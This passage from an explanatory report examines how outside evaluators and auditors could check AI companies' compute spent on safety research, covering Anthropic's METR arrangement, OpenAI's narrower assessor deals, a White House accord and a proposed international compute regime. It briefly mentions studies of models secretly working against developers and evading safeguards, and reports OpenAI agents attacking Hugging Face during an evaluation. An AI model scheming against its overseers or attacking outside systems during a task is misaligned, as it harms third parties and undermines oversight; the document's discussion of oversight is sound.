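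One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets but make a company's declared safety share harder to judge. OPCW inspectors learn what normal operation looks like by seeing many plants. An evaluator who knows only one company can't easily tell whether its definition of safety research is unusually broad.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing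 the redacted text. Less established evaluators start with narrower access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

None of the three exclusions should prevent a check on the safety share. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. That helps because the reason for a job is often clearer from a conversation than from a log. Anthropic treats details of its computing power as a commercial secret, though, so METR might see the full breakdown but be unable to publish it. The percentage is presumably less sensitive, since Anthropic has already published one.

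Clubic also reports that Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and doesn't need the bank's invitation, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

METR's November review, which began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, gives some idea of what outsiders can see. Anthropic gave METR about 15 interviews and data on training compute in many areas, spending on AI agents, staff numbers and internal surveys. This is close to what an auditor of the safety share would need, so that kind of access is feasible.

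Publication was harder, because Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report METR submitted, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but a table of compute use by broad activity would reveal much less.

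### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but none of the work it has described includes checking how it divides its compute. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

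These could be valuable studies, but they fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the studies are short, that the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that none of the studies covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A compute pledge would be one such commitment. Mikita Balesni, who recently left OpenAI, says that during his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

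The interview rules would make it particularly hard to judge purpose. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a "safety" job was really meant to improve a product, Apollo might have to leave that out.

However, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Such a statement would work much like the *unverified* rating in export checks.

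### The auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company agrees to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

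The auditor's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This includes whether a company would notice its model breaking into another organisation's computers. It doesn't include how the company divides its compute, so a company with excellent monitoring and no safety research could apparently pass.

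The companies could still ask the same auditors to check a compute share, but the results might not be comparable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The accord does commit the companies to regular meetings on shared standards, where they could agree on which activities count as safety research. Five of the six develop leading models, so those five would have an interest in a broad definition.

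### An OPCW for compute

Some researchers want an international body with legal powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could stop the training of dangerously powerful models. Its inspirations include the CWC, the OPCW and nuclear safeguards. Governments would limit how much compute a developer could use, track chips from the factory onwards, license their use, and audit supply chains and computing logs.

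Al Ramiah and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of about 101,000 H200 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2023. The researchers accept that compute is only an indirect guide to danger, and that governments would have to revise the limits as developers learn to do more with less compute.

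Such a body could confirm a company's total compute much more reliably than an invited evaluator could. But the limits would apply whatever the compute was for. A company would exceed the limit for a training run if it used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train an automated alignment researcher, and it could stay below the limit without doing any safety research. This makes the limits easier to enforce, because inspectors never have to decide what a job was for.

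Al Ramiah and colleagues also argue that, without clear rules, inspectors have no benchmark for judging violations. A safety share has this problem, since no law or treaty sets one. A national auditor could check an American company's promise to the American public without a treaty. If governments agreed on a minimum safety share for their companies, an international body would become useful, because neither China nor the United States would have much reason to trust an auditor chosen by the other country's companies. Even then, governments might not use their right to demand an inspection, just as they have never used the challenge inspections allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

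### Inputs and results

A more basic objection is that the public needs safe models, and a compute share only measures effort. One company might spend 30% of its research compute on poor safety work, while another spends 5% and solves an important problem. Compute can also understate a company's effort, because some safety research needs many people and few chips. Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests would assess the models themselves, and a government agency could block those that fail. He compares this with aviation, where aircraft must pass technical inspections before they go into service.

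A company could also easily meet a compute target by wasting compute. Suppose it uses 1,000 units, including 100 for safety, and has another 100 units idle. If it runs repetitive safety evaluations on the idle chips, its safety share rises from 10% to 18% (200 of 1,100 units). Every log would be accurate and every job would be a genuine test, but the company might learn nothing from the tests.

These are strong reasons not to treat the share as a measure of safety, but testing finished models also has gaps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. An inspection just before public release would have come too late to prevent that attack. Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, and researchers need compute to develop better tests.

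The share is most relevant to promises about effort, like the one OpenAI made in 2023. It also matters to Amodei's case for slowing down, in which he argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to advance alignment. A series of audited figures for each activity would show within months whether they were putting more compute into that work.
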